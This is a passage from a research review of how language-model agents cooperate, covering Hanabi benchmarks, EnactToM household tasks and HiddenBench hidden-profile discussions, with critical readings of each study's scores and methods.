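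Ramesh and colleagues took this as a sign that the model wasn't making good use of the lists. But the evidence that the lists did harm is weak. In Watson, a single game that ended at 3 points lowered the ten-game average from 13.2 to 12.2, more than the 0.9 points gained by removing the lists. Every game also used the same deck, so the repeated games could not show whether the lists would help with other deals. The result shows little more than that the lists alone are unlikely to help this model much on this deck.

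All four reasoning models that Ramesh and colleagues compared scored lower when they had to keep their own records. From Sherlock to Mycroft, o3's score fell by about 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini's by 2.1, and o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about 3.7 each. In Mycroft, a model has to update its notes after every hint and track cards that change position when someone plays or discards.

The notes contained many errors. In some of the five-player games, o4-mini graded its own notes and Grok-3-mini's against the correct deductions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave Grok-3-mini's notes 0.46 and its own only 0.25, so a bias towards its own work can't explain the gap. Poor note-keeping may therefore account for part of what looks like poor theory of mind in a long game. Laban and colleagues found a related weakness in models that had no partner.

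Asking for more suggestions before each move did not reliably solve the problem. When Grok-3-mini generated five candidate moves and chose among them, its score rose by about 1.5 points on average in Watson but only 0.1 in Sherlock, where the candidates were usually nearly identical. Ramesh and colleagues also gave separate copies of a model different jobs, such as finding safe discards or inferring partners' intentions from past moves. In two-player games, they removed the copy that inferred intentions because it made the scores too erratic. One game reached 23 points, while a few others stayed below 10.

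### What counts as a score

Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life, whereas Bard and colleagues followed the published rules in their original benchmark and gave such a team zero.

The scoring rule can make a large difference. If a team averages 16 points but loses all its lives in two games out of ten, and its scores in those two games were typical, its average under the published rules is 12.8, because those games count as zero. A program that almost never loses all its lives scores nearly the same under both rules. The models therefore probably trail the best programs by more than the difference in scores.

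The weakest models benefit especially. Games by Mistral Medium 3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually ended early, after about 20 to 25 turns on average. Even with five players, a team has to draw 30 cards to empty the deck, at most one a turn, and then everyone gets one more turn. A team that keeps a life and falls short of a perfect score therefore plays at least 35 turns. Under the published rules, most of these two models' games would probably count as zero.

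Rescoring the old games would not make the comparison fair, because the rule also affects how a team should play. If a team keeps its points after losing its last life, a player with one life left can gamble on an unknown card at the end, but under the published rules that gamble could lose all the points. Ramesh and colleagues told models when the final round had begun, partly to encourage the last player to take such risks.

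Other differences between benchmarks can matter just as much. In two-player games, DeepSeek R1 scored 6 points in *SPIN-Bench* and 14.2 in Watson. Ramesh and colleagues describe their scoring rule as the same, so scoring doesn't explain the gap. They point out that *SPIN-Bench* didn't report how many games or which decks it used, so chance could have played a part.

Another possible cause is the way the software handles invalid answers. Yao and colleagues allowed up to ten retries after an illegal move before counting the game as lost. DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and Ramesh and colleagues recommend asking again until the answer is valid, or resuming the game from the last valid move. If R1 lost games through such errors in the earlier test, its score of 6 is a poor measure of how well it cooperates. OpenAI's o1 scored 16.4 with two players in the same test, so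 the benchmark did not produce low scores for every model.

### Inferring the reason for a hint

A team's score doesn't show whether partners understood each other. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, measured this more directly in five-player games with 14 models. Each hint went through the same steps:

1. The player giving the hint writes down the reason for it and predicts how the partner will interpret it.
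2. The partner writes down what they think the reason was.
3. After the game, another language model grades how well the partner's interpretation matches the real reason, and how well the prediction matches the interpretation.

Models were better at interpreting a hint than at predicting how a partner would interpret one. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 87 out of 100 for interpretation and 68 for prediction. Models that did better at either task also tended to score higher in the game, with a linear correlation of 0.76 for interpretation and 0.58 for prediction.

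Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more for cooperation than predicting how the partner will understand yours. But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for interpretation and from about 0.1 to 0.85 for prediction, so the order could easily be reversed. A generally stronger model is also likely to be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, even if neither ability causes the other.

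Some models could explain hints without playing well. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82 on interpretation and Qwen3-30B scored 73, but Llama's teams averaged the equivalent of 1.8 points out of 25 and Qwen's averaged 4.9. This resembles the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, although Llama could also have lost points through mistakes unrelated to its partners.

All the game scores in this test are low. R1's games averaged the equivalent of only 7.5 points and lasted 26 rounds on average. If a round means one player's turn, the games ended before the team could have emptied the deck, which would lower the scores however well the partners understood each other.

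In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a harder inference, based on the finesse. A partner hints at a card that looks playable, but the player should wait because another card has to be played first. Sun and colleagues sometimes added a *belief graph*, which describes what each player believes about the cards and about the others' beliefs.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, chose correctly in 80% of 20 trials with an accurate graph and 10% without one. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only about 20% of the time with or without the graph. It reached 100% when a search program ranked the moves and the model had to choose from the top three, although in that setup the program had done much of the reasoning.

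Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in all 20 trials without help, and in all 20 when it had to use the program's shortlist. When it could see the shortlist but was free to ignore it, it chose correctly only twice. All these trials repeated one situation, so they show how strongly a prompt's wording can affect an answer, but not how often models understand a finesse in general.

The effect of agreed conventions on whole games is less certain. Teams averaged 2.8 points without conventions and 6.4 with them, but the higher figure comes from only five games with the best version Sun and colleagues tried. A related version, which also tracked what partners knew, averaged 3.9 over 12 games. Removing the record of earlier moves from the prompt alone raised the score from 2.8 to 4.2, so some of the improvement may come from a shorter prompt.

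### Teams of different models

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether language models fail with unfamiliar partners, as programs trained by self-play often do, by putting one Grok-3-mini player in teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. In Mycroft, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3 points and all-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 14.9. Including one Grok-3-mini player raised the o4-mini teams' score by about 1.7 points, nearly half the gap between those averages, although that player made at most about half of the moves.

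The mixed teams' scores did not collapse as scores do when separately trained self-play programs are paired. This may be because language models mostly take hints literally or use conventions that appear in all their training data. The scoring rule also makes the mixed teams' result look better, because a mixed team that loses all its lives keeps its points. The result comes from a single pair of models, so other combinations might coordinate poorly.

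### Training on Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with four billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. Before they trained it, the model made a basic mistake about what its partner knew. At the start of a game, it could see that its partner held two 1s, both safe to play. It treated pointing them out as redundant, as if the partner could see them too, and pointed out a 3 instead.

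The first training method had the model imitate games played by o3 and Grok-3-mini. The model learned to point out 1s at the start and to play them, and its average score rose by about 21%. The second method started again from the original model and used reinforcement learning. The model chose moves in positions from 160 games played by o3 and received a higher reward for moves that o3 had rated more highly.

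Reinforcement learning worked much better. On decks it had not trained on, the model's average score rose from 4.8 to 12.3 points in Sherlock, within about three points of o4-mini, and from 1.7 to 8.3 in Mycroft.

For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues trained MAPPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, from scratch on 64,000 games for each team size. Its average score across team sizes did not exceed 6.4 points in any stretch of 6,400 games. The language model used about 1/1,600 as many games, but it had already been trained on text and also had o3's evaluation of each move.

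The Hanabi training also improved the model's performance on some other tasks. In one, ten copies of the model each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden total. The copies can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the sum is too high or too low. They succeeded in about 61% of games before the training and 72% after. Accuracy on questions about the order of events in very long texts rose from 37.2% to 43.6%, while results on a mathematics competition hardly changed.

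The guessing game involves no messages and no partner whose knowledge the model can track, so the improvement there could come from reacting more steadily to feedback. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a further reason to be cautious. They trained a similar model by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, and its score in a larger version of Hanabi rose by 22.9%. But a model trained only on noughts and crosses, where both players see everything and want opposite outcomes, also improved at the small version. Some of what a model gains from Hanabi training may therefore be general skill at taking turns and planning ahead.

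## A household test that separates stating a partner's beliefs from acting on them

Hanabi players have almost no chance to send a message to the wrong partner or ignore a partner's constraints. Both errors can happen in EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues released in May 2026 and in which language-model agents do chores in a simulated house. After each attempt, the agents answer questions about what their partners know. Each attempt gets one score for acting on beliefs about partners (functional theory of mind) and another for stating them (literal theory of mind).

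### The house and its rules

The agents move around a furnished 3D house, search for objects, carry them, and open or close things such as fridges and cabinets. About three quarters of the 300 tasks have three agents, and nearly all the rest have two. All agents in a task get the same vague description of it, such as getting the house ready for an inspection. The details are in each agent's *secrets*, private notes that might name the right cabinet or a room the agent may not enter. The secrets are not supposed to include advice on whom to tell.

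Every task restricts which rooms agents can enter and how many messages they can send. In 172 tasks, fixed links also determine who can write to whom, so a fact may have to pass through a third agent. Juneja and colleagues compare this to a hospital where a nurse reports to the attending physician and never directly to a specialist. In 48 tasks, an object in one room controls something in another, so an agent can't see the effect of its own action.

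Half the tasks are purely cooperative, and in the other half agents also have private objectives. Juneja and colleagues describe these objectives as not directly in conflict with the shared goal, but in one published task the team has to leave a fridge open and one agent's private objective is to have it closed. That agent announces at turn 14 that it will close the fridge, and does so at turn 15. Sharing more facts would not have saved the plan, because the agent had a different objective.

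### Checking that a task is solvable

A coding agent writes the tasks, starting with a formal goal. The goal can include the K operator, which here means that an agent has seen a fact or received a message about it. For example, a goal might require that the bowl is on the table, that the cabinet is open, and that agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows the bowl is on the table. The last requirement is written K₀K₁(the bowl is on the table).

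Ordinary planning programs can't interpret K, so software translates the goal:

1. Each piece of knowledge becomes a plain true-or-false statement. "Agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table" is one, and "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows" is another.
2. A new action, *observe*, makes the first statement true once the bowl is on the table, because agent 1 is in the same room.
3. Other new actions, *inform*, pass knowledge from agent 1 to agent 0. Each uses up a message token, and agent 1 starts with two.
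4. The goal now contains only plain statements, and a standard planning program looks for a sequence of actions that makes them all true.

In this example, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table and sees it there. It uses one message to tell agent 0 where the bowl is and the other to say that it knows this. Agent 0 opens the cabinet. If the program finds any such sequence, the task counts as solvable.

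However, the planning program has access to every secret, and the published example doesn't require an agent to learn which table is correct before using it. A successful search therefore shows that the team has enough moves and messages, but agents who know only their own secrets might still have to guess.

A second check uses the full-information baseline, dropping any task that agents fail when all the secrets are revealed to everyone. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were impossible even with full information. The real test allows twice as many turns and messages as the baseline, or about 19 turns on average.

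A team solves a task if the house ends up in the right physical state. The parts of the goal that contain K supply the belief questions, such as what agent 2 would report about whether a cabinet is open, and don't count towards solving the task. Models did badly on tasks with one, two or three nested K operators. But a team can solve these tasks without satisfying the K parts, so the results can't show whether extra levels of knowledge make acting harder.

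### The scores

Each model attempts every task three times, with three measures of success:

- The *average pass rate* is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- *Pass@3* is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once.
- *Pass^3* is the share of tasks that it solves all three times.

For example, if a model solves one task three times, another once and two others never, its average is 4 out of 12, or 33%. Its Pass@3 is 50% and its Pass^3 is 25%. Juneja and colleagues emphasise Pass^3 because a single success in three attempts could be luck.

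They tested seven models on a standard set of tasks and a hard set. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Standard: tasks, average | Standard: tasks, Pass^3 | Standard: beliefs, average | Hard: tasks, average | Hard: tasks, Pass^3 | Hard: beliefs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 42.5 |
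| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5* | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 10.8 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2* | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 36.7 |

*Some attempts by these models are missing and count as failures.

On the hard set, the models did much better on the belief questions than on the tasks, averaging 45.0% and 5.2%. No model solved any task all three times, so Pass^3 was 0% for tasks, compared with 16.4% for belief questions.

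On the standard set, the seven models showed almost no gap, averaging 18.7% on tasks and 19.1% on belief questions. Both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. From the standard to the hard set, task scores fell but belief scores more than doubled. Juneja and colleagues don't explain why questions about harder tasks should be so much easier.

Juneja and colleagues describe 150 tasks in each set, but the scores seem to come from fewer. The percentages fit 40 tasks (22 cooperative and 18 with private objectives), and the margins of error fit 120 attempts per model. If so, the seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 attempts at hard tasks, and a model solved the same task more than once in only two cases, so most of the successes were probably lucky. With only 40 tasks, though, a model that could reliably solve 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of a Pass^3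 of zero.

### How the hard tasks were bred

Low scores on the hard set partly reflect how its tasks were made. The coding agent that writes new tasks is given earlier ones as examples. Tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. According to an appendix, the software normally accepts a task only if the target model fails it when the secrets are kept private and solves it when they are all revealed.

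This kind of selection can produce a gap by itself. Even if models were equally good at household tasks and belief questions, keeping the tasks that models fail without selecting the questions in the same way would lower task scores but not necessarily belief scores. The hidden profiles that Li and colleagues screened have a similar bias.

The bias doesn't fully explain the low scores, because models that weren't used to select the hard tasks also did poorly on them. Gemini-Pro's average fell from 39.2% to 6.7%, and neither Gemini model was among the three whose failures determined the selection.

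It is less clear that scattered knowledge makes these tasks hard. If the acceptance check uses one attempt of each kind, a task can pass it by chance. A model that solves a task half the time, with or without the secrets, will fail the ordinary attempt and pass the full-information one a quarter of the time. Full-information scores for all seven models would address this, but Juneja and colleagues don't report any.

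The belief questions have two weaknesses. Agents answer them after the episode, when messages may have cleared up a misunderstanding that had already hurt the team. The questions also come from the K operators in the goal, which may concern a different fact from the one that decided the task. For example, an agent could correctly report that its partner knows the fridge is open, even though the team failed because nobody told that partner which cabinet to use. This would not show that the agent failed to act on what it knew, because the correct answer and the failure concern different facts.

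An earlier version of the test, EmToM, gave different figures for ten models. On its hard tasks, the models succeeded 2.6–5.3% of the time and answered 30–47% of belief questions correctly, similar to the later result. But it also showed a gap on the standard tasks, where models succeeded 5–21% of the time and answered 30–46% of belief questions correctly. DeepSeek-v3.2's belief score on the standard tasks fell from 34.6% to 0.0% in the later version, possibly because of the missing attempts. The low scores on hard tasks are therefore better established than the size of the gap on standard tasks.

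### Three failures, turn by turn

The logs show more directly what went wrong. In one cooperative task, the agents must put a picture frame on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but is not allowed to enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet but is not allowed in there. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact.

- **Turns 1–4:** Agent 0 searches for objects and sends no message.
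- **Turn 5:** Agent 1 asks agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40. The number is a guess.
- **Turns 6–10:** Agent 2 fetches the frame and puts it on cabinet 40. Meanwhile, agent 0 opens a chest of drawers.
- **Turns 12–13:** Agent 2 reports that the frame is in place. Agent 1 replies that all the goals are complete.
- **Turn 16:** Agent 0 finally asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but the episode is about to end.

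Juneja and colleagues class this as withheld information, and a message from agent 0 at turn 1 would probably have prevented it. But agent 1 also made a serious mistake by passing on a guess as fact and later confirming that the result was right, so agent 2 had no reason to ask anyone else.

In another task, agent 1 wants a bowl on a kitchen counter. It wastes two messages, at turns 8 and 9, asking agent 0 to put the bowl there. At turn 10, agent 0 replies that it isn't allowed to enter the kitchen, so agent 1 will have to do it.

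Juneja and colleagues say that agent 1 could have found the restriction in the shared context, but elsewhere they list room restrictions among the agents' secrets. If agent 1 had no way to know about this one, its first request was reasonable, and agent 0 should have mentioned the restriction sooner. Omar's mistake was clearer because he knew that Ines could not enter the bedroom.

The third failure involves four agents. Agent 3 knows that a glass belongs on table 18, and it can write only to agent 1. At turn 8, it tries to send the table number to agent 0. The software blocks the message and states that agent 3 can write only to agent 1. At turn 10, agent 3 writes to agent 1, but only to say that a chest in a bedroom needs closing. At turn 12, it tries to write to agent 0 again, and the software blocks that message too. Agent 1 never receives the table number.

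This is the clearest mistake of the three, because the software had just shown agent 3 whom it could reach. It is also weak evidence about theory of mind, since agent 3 would have needed little insight into a partner to remember a rule about its own messages and respond to an error notice.

### What the audit can support

Juneja and colleagues read the logs of 40 failures and attributed 37 of them, or 93%, to epistemic coordination.

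| Type of failure | Cases out of 40 |
|---|---|
| A fact withheld until too late | 7 |
| A broken relay, in which an agent acts but doesn't make sure that its partner knows | 8 |
| A misrouted message | 4 |
| An ignored partner constraint, or sabotage or disclosure of a private objective | 18 together, with no separate counts |
| Other | 3 |

The 18 in the table is 37 minus the published counts. That category covers sabotage, which comes from conflicting aims. If any of the 18 were sabotage, less than 93% of failures come purely from differences in what people know, but the paper doesn't show how much less.

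In the published example of a broken relay, agent 1 opens a fridge at turn 3. At turn 19, it tells everyone which objects it has found and that the team still needs a bottle, but doesn't mention the fridge. This was a real lapse, because the goal required agent 0 to know that the fridge was open. But knowledge goals don't count towards solving the task, so the silence alone could not have made the team fail, and the missing bottle may have been the reason.

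Juneja and colleagues did the audit themselves and report no measure of agreement between readers. Stricter rules can give a much lower share, at least with other kinds of logs. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) could isolate a problem with a partner's role, knowledge or intentions in only 39 of 242 records of misalignment between agents.

Changing the secrets gives better evidence of cause. When Juneja and colleagues let the secrets include instructions, such as whom to ask and what to pass on, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The tasks probably differed too, since the coding agent writes the secrets along with everything else. Still, the increase suggests that working out what to communicate is a substantial part of the difficulty, though more than half of the attempts failed even with instructions.

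### Why belief questions can mislead

Other experiments test the gap between stating and acting more simply. Riemer and colleagues asked models to predict the moves of a rock, paper, scissors opponent who always played the same move. They also told Llama-3 70B which move the opponent was about to make, so missing knowledge could not explain its mistakes. It still fell 0.24 points a round short of perfect play, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that had to learn the opponent's habit for itself.

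Conversely, a low score on belief questions can underestimate how well a model will act. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves correctly but fell just 0.07 points a round short.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested a smaller step, from stating what someone knows to predicting what they will do. In one of its 1,147 stories, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to determine whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Random guessing would get each question right half the time.

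GPT-5, added in a later version, answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge correctly, 64.4% about behaviour and 40.0% about reasonableness. A score below 50% suggests a systematic mistake, probably that the model judges Mary by what the reader knows. The questions only ask about a story, so the drop shows that a model can fail to use a belief even when it doesn't have to act.

Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what Mary knew raised its score on behaviour from 67.0% to 96.9%, and on reasonableness from 24.9% to 84.1%. Asking it to think step by step raised them only to 77.2% and 39.4%. GPT-4o also improved with the reminder, but still scored only 42.2% on reasonableness. In many of these cases, the model could evidently work out what Mary knew but didn't use it to answer the next question.

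Stating expectations about a partner before acting doesn't always help agents. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested this in another simulated house, where two agents did chores without sending messages. The study combined four models with four levels of information about the partner and the objects. Making agents predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, even though it led them to mention their partners far more often.

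The predictions were often poor. The two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time, even when they could see everything. The reminder in the supermarket stories, by contrast, usually contained a correct answer that directly determined the answer to the next question. Letting agents see what their partner was doing helped more, because it reduced unnecessary work for all four models.

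A model's stated belief might also differ from the information it relies on, so *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) estimates beliefs from the model's internal activity as well. It finds a gap between belief and action with both methods. Writing out some reasoning before acting may help. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), models have to show their understanding by choosing an action, such as asking or telling a teammate something. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose without writing anything first.

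### Newer models, with beliefs supplied

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (October 2026), Yin, Guo and colleagues tested several newer models with a control that EnactToM lacks. They asked the models about people's beliefs, had them make decisions in a separate request, and then had them decide again with the correct beliefs supplied.

In one test, a model had to schedule five meetings for five people, some of whom had missed a change to somebody's calendar. For each person, it had to propose the best schedule that person could make from what they knew. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out what each person believed in all 455 cases, but only 67.9% of its schedules were the best available.

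On a slightly different set of 335 cases, supplying the partner's beliefs raised Claude's score from 69% to 77% when they were in words and to 84% when they were in symbols. With the beliefs in words, 43 of Claude's schedules broke no rule but moved more existing appointments than necessary, or ones with a higher penalty for moving. These schedules show a weakness in planning, but comparing only belief and action scores would have counted them as failures to use beliefs.

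A model can also choose a good schedule without considering someone's point of view. In 466 of 485 cases, the best schedule given all the facts was also a best schedule for the person who had missed some of them, so a model could score 96% while ignoring what each person knew. In the 19 cases where the difference mattered, Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 right, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each.

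Yin and colleagues also ran 40 household tasks in which two agents had seen different things. Without being given the correct beliefs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each solved 95% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.5%. The tasks were not trivial, since a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved only 55%. Its score rose to 75% when it was given the correct beliefs, so missing or mistaken beliefs explain some of its failures. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B solved only 20% even with the correct beliefs, although with the same help it correctly answered all 218 separate questions about where an agent would look for an object.

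These scores are far higher than any in EnactToM, but the tests differ in ways that favour the newer models. In the 40 tasks that Yin and colleagues used, the model reads the whole history and directs the work, whereas each EnactToM agent sees only its own part and can send few messages. The 40 tasks also weren't developed from models' failures, as EnactToM's were. There seem to be no published EnactToM scores for models released in late 2026, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would carry over.

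## Groups of language models that must pool scattered facts

Agents in EnactToM must search rooms and carry objects as well as talk, so a team can fail for many reasons. In a hidden profile, the agents only talk and vote. In 2026, Li and colleagues presented HiddenBench, their set of 65 hidden profiles, at the machine-learning conference ICML.

### Four facts about an evacuation

In one task, four community leaders must choose where to evacuate a village threatened by heavy rain. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others don't.

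| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies | Everyone |
| A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers | Everyone |
| A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where a school is usable but lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails | Everyone |
| The river is just below the bridge | Leader 1 |
| A dam upstream will release water in a minute | Leader 2 |
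| The supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Leader 3 |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Leader 4 |

Anyone who knows about both the river and the dam can work out that water is about to reach the bridge. Anyone who knows about both the truck and the fire can work out that the tunnel route is blocked. That leaves North Hill, because the mudslide covers only the trails and the driveway is still open.

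A group that learns only one of these pairs, the river and the dam, can rule out West City, but East Town still looks better than a school without privacy. The members therefore have to share all four private facts.

The leaders may also fail to see that their facts matter. The news that the river is below the bridge can sound reassuring on its own. In another version of the task, where West City is the right answer, Li and colleagues use almost the same statement as a shared fact in the city's favour.

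### The scores

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments with people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57. They tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, running every task ten times with each model in groups of three or four copies of that model. A group's score is the share of its members who vote for the right option.

Before discussion, between 8.2% and 21.7% of members voted correctly, depending on the model. Discussion raised the average only to 30.1%, compared with a full-information baseline of 80.7%.

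Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro did best. Discussion raised their score from 21.7% to 67.1%, though the model scored 98.1% when given all the facts. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash came next at 55.0%. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and the versions of GPT-5 did little better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini. How well a model solved the tasks on its own was therefore a poor predictor of how well its groups did.

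Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had written to 24 groups of four people, to check that the tasks work as hidden profiles. Each group chatted online for 15 minutes. Members earned $1 for a correct final answer and another $1 if the whole group was right.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

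GPT-4.1 used a complete set of facts better than people did but gained less from discussion. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1. With so few groups and only three tasks, this difference is weak evidence that people pool facts better, but the results show that people also found these tasks difficult.

### Facts that nobody asks for

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents can use a fact once someone has stated it, but don't consider what others might know and haven't said. In the transcripts, members of the better groups noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more, while the worse groups agreed on East Town before anyone had shared the private facts.

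The paper's main evidence is the forced-disclosure experiment, in which GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on 18 tasks. The 3.7% looks too low, because the paper's results by group size imply that GPT-4.1 scored about 34% across all 65 tasks. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were chosen at random, and a random sample should rarely be so much harder than the full set. The two experiments may have used different settings or scoring rules. Even measured from 34%, forced disclosure made a very large difference.

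The results of a second intervention fit the diagnosis less well. Li and colleagues added a secretary, an agent that summarised after each round what the others had disclosed. GPT-4.1's score rose only to 24.1%, as one would expect if members had never disclosed the important facts. But Gemini-2.5-Flash's score rose from 17.3% to 71.3%. A summary contains no new facts, so either the Gemini groups had already stated many of the facts and then failed to use them, or seeing the summary led members to add what was missing.

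Most changes to the instructions made little difference. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 20–24% when told to be constructive or cooperative, and 22% when told to think step by step. The most combative instructions produced 26% correct votes, but no group reached a correct majority. Telling the agents to share all their information raised the score from the usual 23.3% to 46.7%, about halfway to the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with full information.

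More rounds of discussion didn't solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions strengthen a wrong consensus. The margins of error are wide enough that the final drop could be chance, but there is no sign that longer discussion would have led the groups to the right answer.

Larger groups did worse. The generated tasks are designed to make every private fact necessary, so each extra agent adds another fact that its holder must share. The last column below shows how often agents would share all the facts if they shared each one with probability 0.8.

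| Agents | Tasks | GPT-4.1 after discussion | Chance that every fact comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 51.4% | 51% |
| 4 | 58 | 32.1% | 41% |
| 5 | 5 | 18.0% | 33% |
| 6 | 5 | 28.3% | 26% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.3% | 21% |

Much of the decline could therefore happen even if agents in large groups were as willing to share as those in small ones. The groups of seven did far worse than this simple model predicts, but each of the larger sizes was tested on only five tasks, and no two sizes used the same tasks.

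### Not knowing that anything is missing

The agents in HiddenBench may have failed to share facts because Li and colleagues never told them that their information differed. An agent has little reason to repeat its notes if it assumes that everyone has read them. The prompt also asked for replies of one or two sentences.

When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents that they had different information, the model's score on these three tasks rose from 23.3% to 36.7%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the full-information baseline. Whether a test should include this warning depends on the situation it is meant to represent. Specialists on a medical team know that their colleagues have seen other results, but two coding agents may not know that they have read different versions of a file.

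Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 both wrote most of the tasks and decided which to keep. The screening used only votes cast before discussion, so it did not directly favour tasks on which discussion fails. The tasks also mislead other models, as their low scores before discussion show. But 57 of the 65 tasks reflect one model's idea of a misleading clue, and nearly all of them have the same form, with one short decisive fact for each agent.

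*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) tests agents that know exactly what their partner lacks. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have to match shapes and colours to positions in a row. Only Alice knows the order of the shapes, and only Bob knows the colour of each shape. The prompt tells each agent what the other knows, and no shared fact points to a wrong answer.

Suppose the row is a blue square, a red triangle and a green circle. Alice can write "square, triangle, circle" and Bob can write "the circle is green, the square is blue, the triangle is red". Both can then complete the row. This method solves a puzzle of any size in two turns, and Cadet and colleagues allowed two turns per piece.

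The table gives the percentage of five-piece puzzles that each model solved. The pairs received no feedback on their progress.

| Model | One agent with all the facts | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 | 100 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 100 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 43.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 80 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 usually shared everything at once. The other models tended to send one piece at a time, and the two weakest often ignored their partner's messages. Sending single pieces was risky despite the generous turn limit, because each agent could see only the latest message from each side. It had to enter each piece in its own copy of the puzzle before the next message arrived.

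Some agents also misjudged what their partner could see. In one game, GPT-4o, playing Alice, asked Bob to confirm her arrangement, which he could not see. Bob replied with a new, incorrect order. In an early version of the test, some agents shared nothing, and Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents expected their partner to see their moves. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the partner would receive only the message, so the agents scored in the table had this help.

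Feedback could help or harm. Telling each agent whether its own half was finished raised the share of puzzles gpt-oss-120B solved from 53.3% to 93.3%. Claude 3.5 agents solved 83.3% when they knew whether each half was finished, but only 36.7% when they also learned which positions were wrong in both halves, perhaps because an agent can't make sense of errors in a grid it can't see.

GPT-5's perfect score contrasts with its poor results in HiddenBench, where a version that used minimal reasoning fell 75 percentage points short of its full-information baseline. The amount of reasoning may explain some of the difference. The contrast also fits the diagnosis by Li and colleagues, since an agent with a blank space where the colours should be can see that something is missing, while a community leader who has a plausible case for East Town can't.

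### Models from 2026

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a hidden-profile experiment with newer Claude models. Groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. Each model played 400 episodes, and a group succeeded if the better option won a majority of its votes.

Groups of Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded 17–36% of the time, although single agents given every fact came close to 100%. Four voters tossing coins would give the right option at least three votes about 31% of the time.

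Groups of Mythos 5 scored only about 15 percentage points lower when the facts were scattered among members, compared with 31 for Gemini-2.5-Pro in HiddenBench. With 400 episodes, luck can't explain Mythos 5's lead over the other Claude models. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because HiddenBench has more options per task and counts individual votes. Still, groups of language models can evidently overcome most of the difficulty of a hidden profile, at least in this form.

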